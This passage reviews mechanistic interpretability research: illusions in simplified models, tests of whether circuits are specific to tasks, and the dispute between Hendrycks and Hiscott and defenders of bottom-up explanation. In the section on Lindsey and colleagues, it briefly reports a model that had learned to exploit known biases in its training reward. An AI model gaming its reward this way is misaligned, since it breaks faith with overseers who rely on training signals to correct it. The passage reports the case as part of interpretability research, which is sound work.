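A simplified model can also mislead even when no paths are removed. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer transformers to match brackets, which requires keeping track of which brackets are still open. They then simplified the signals that determine where one attention head attends. With these signals reduced to four dimensions, the simplified model made almost the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements of brackets. On new arrangements, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model was often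 wrong.

A simplified model could also make the original look better than it was. When the researchers made the head attend only to its single best match, the simplified model did slightly better than the original on brackets nested more deeply than in training. They found similar gaps in larger models trained to predict Java code and then tested on other programming languages. A good fit on familiar data therefore did not show whether the simplified model would do better or worse than the original on unfamiliar data.

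### Whether a circuit belongs to its task

To explain a model by combining accounts of its circuits, researchers need circuits that stay the same across examples of a task and differ between tasks. Li and Subramani (*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, 2026) tested both properties in five language models on six tasks, including addition, logic problems and school science questions. They used automatic methods to find the most important parts of the model for each example, and defined a task's circuit as the parts that recurred in at least half of its examples.

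To measure how specific a circuit is, they calculated

specificity gap = drop on task A without A's circuit − average drop on A without another task's circuit.

A large gap means that the circuit matters especially for its own task. With the main method, the results depended heavily on the size of the parts.

| | Attention heads and whole MLPs | Individual MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Typical share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | 88.6% | 3.9% |
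| Specificity gap, in percentage points of accuracy | 0.7 | 29.4 |

The circuits made of large components were stable, but removing one task's circuit harmed other tasks about as much as that task. The neuron circuits were much more specific but changed from example to example. In Gemma 2 2B, the one model where Li and Subramani tried sparse autoencoder features, feature circuits were about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more stable.

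The circuit found for a task can depend more on the search method than on the task. Two methods found component circuits for the same task that shared only 23% of their combined parts, while the circuits that the main method found for different tasks overlapped by 56%.

Addition did not fit the pattern. When the researchers removed only the components exclusive to addition, accuracy fell by 95% on addition and by 25% on the other tasks. Overlap between circuits may also reflect how the model works rather than a failure of the tools. In Llama 3.2-3B, all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of which were whole MLPs, and these may do general work that every task needs. If so, understanding the shared components would reveal little about how the model carries out any particular task.

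### The dispute over bottom-up explanation

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and the writer Laura Hiscott argue that mechanistic interpretability rests on a mistake. They see a neural network as a complex system, like the weather or a mind, whose behaviour comes from countless weak interactions. Meteorologists don't follow individual molecules, and psychologists don't explain a decision neuron by neuron.

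Their best argument is that an explanation short enough for a person to work with has to leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, and they write that if a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, the model itself could probably be far smaller. They also point to a poor track record. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months on one task in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, and the parts they identified worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly.

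Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend a top-down approach such as representation engineering, which Hendrycks helped develop. Researchers using it look for patterns across many neurons that correspond to properties such as honesty, and then strengthen or weaken them. Hendrycks and Hiscott concluded in May 2025 that the field should scale down mechanistic research and plan as if it will fail, although they did not want all of it to stop.

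Some of their evidence is weaker for early layers. They note that models often keep their overall behaviour when researchers remove entire layers, and conclude that studying individual parts reveals little. But deleting the first layer was catastrophic in every model that Lad and colleagues tested. The comparison with meteorology also partly supports studying parts, because forecasters rely on laws of heat and pressure that physicists can derive from the behaviour of molecules.

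Lindsey and colleagues defend bottom-up work mainly as a way to find hypotheses. A researcher who already suspects that a model represents honesty can test for it with simple tools. The hard part is thinking of the right hypothesis, and they expect this to get harder as models become more capable. In a model that had learned to exploit known biases in its training reward, they were surprised to find that features for those biases were active in every conversation, even where the biases were irrelevant. They acknowledge that their sense of surprise is subjective because they did not write down their expectations in advance. They say that a trained researcher can often understand the overall picture in a graph within one or two hours, not counting the tests that follow.

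This defence partly answers the argument from compression. A researcher doesn't have to hold 30 million features in mind at once, because they can store them and look up the few that are active on a given prompt. But safety also depends on prompts that nobody has tried, and the tests on changed sentences and brackets show how easily a local explanation can fail on those. Lindsey and colleagues accept a version of this point, writing that if their current methods found no problem in a model, this would be only modest evidence that the model was safe.

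The defenders have since changed their methods more than their goal. Lindsey and colleagues expected something better to replace cross-layer transcoders, and Anthropic's later study of line breaks combined feature graphs with direct measurements of the quantities involved. In its 2026 work on a global workspace, Anthropic read word-like content directly from internal states, which is closer to what Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend. Bushnaq and colleagues still want to explain a network from its smallest parts, but they think researchers have been using the wrong parts.

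Others prefer partial explanations for limited purposes. Li and Subramani think that finding circuits can still be useful if researchers make narrower claims about what a circuit shows. Google DeepMind's advice to treat early fact lookup as a black box follows similar reasoning. For such work, explanations have to fit together only within the part of the network relevant to the question.
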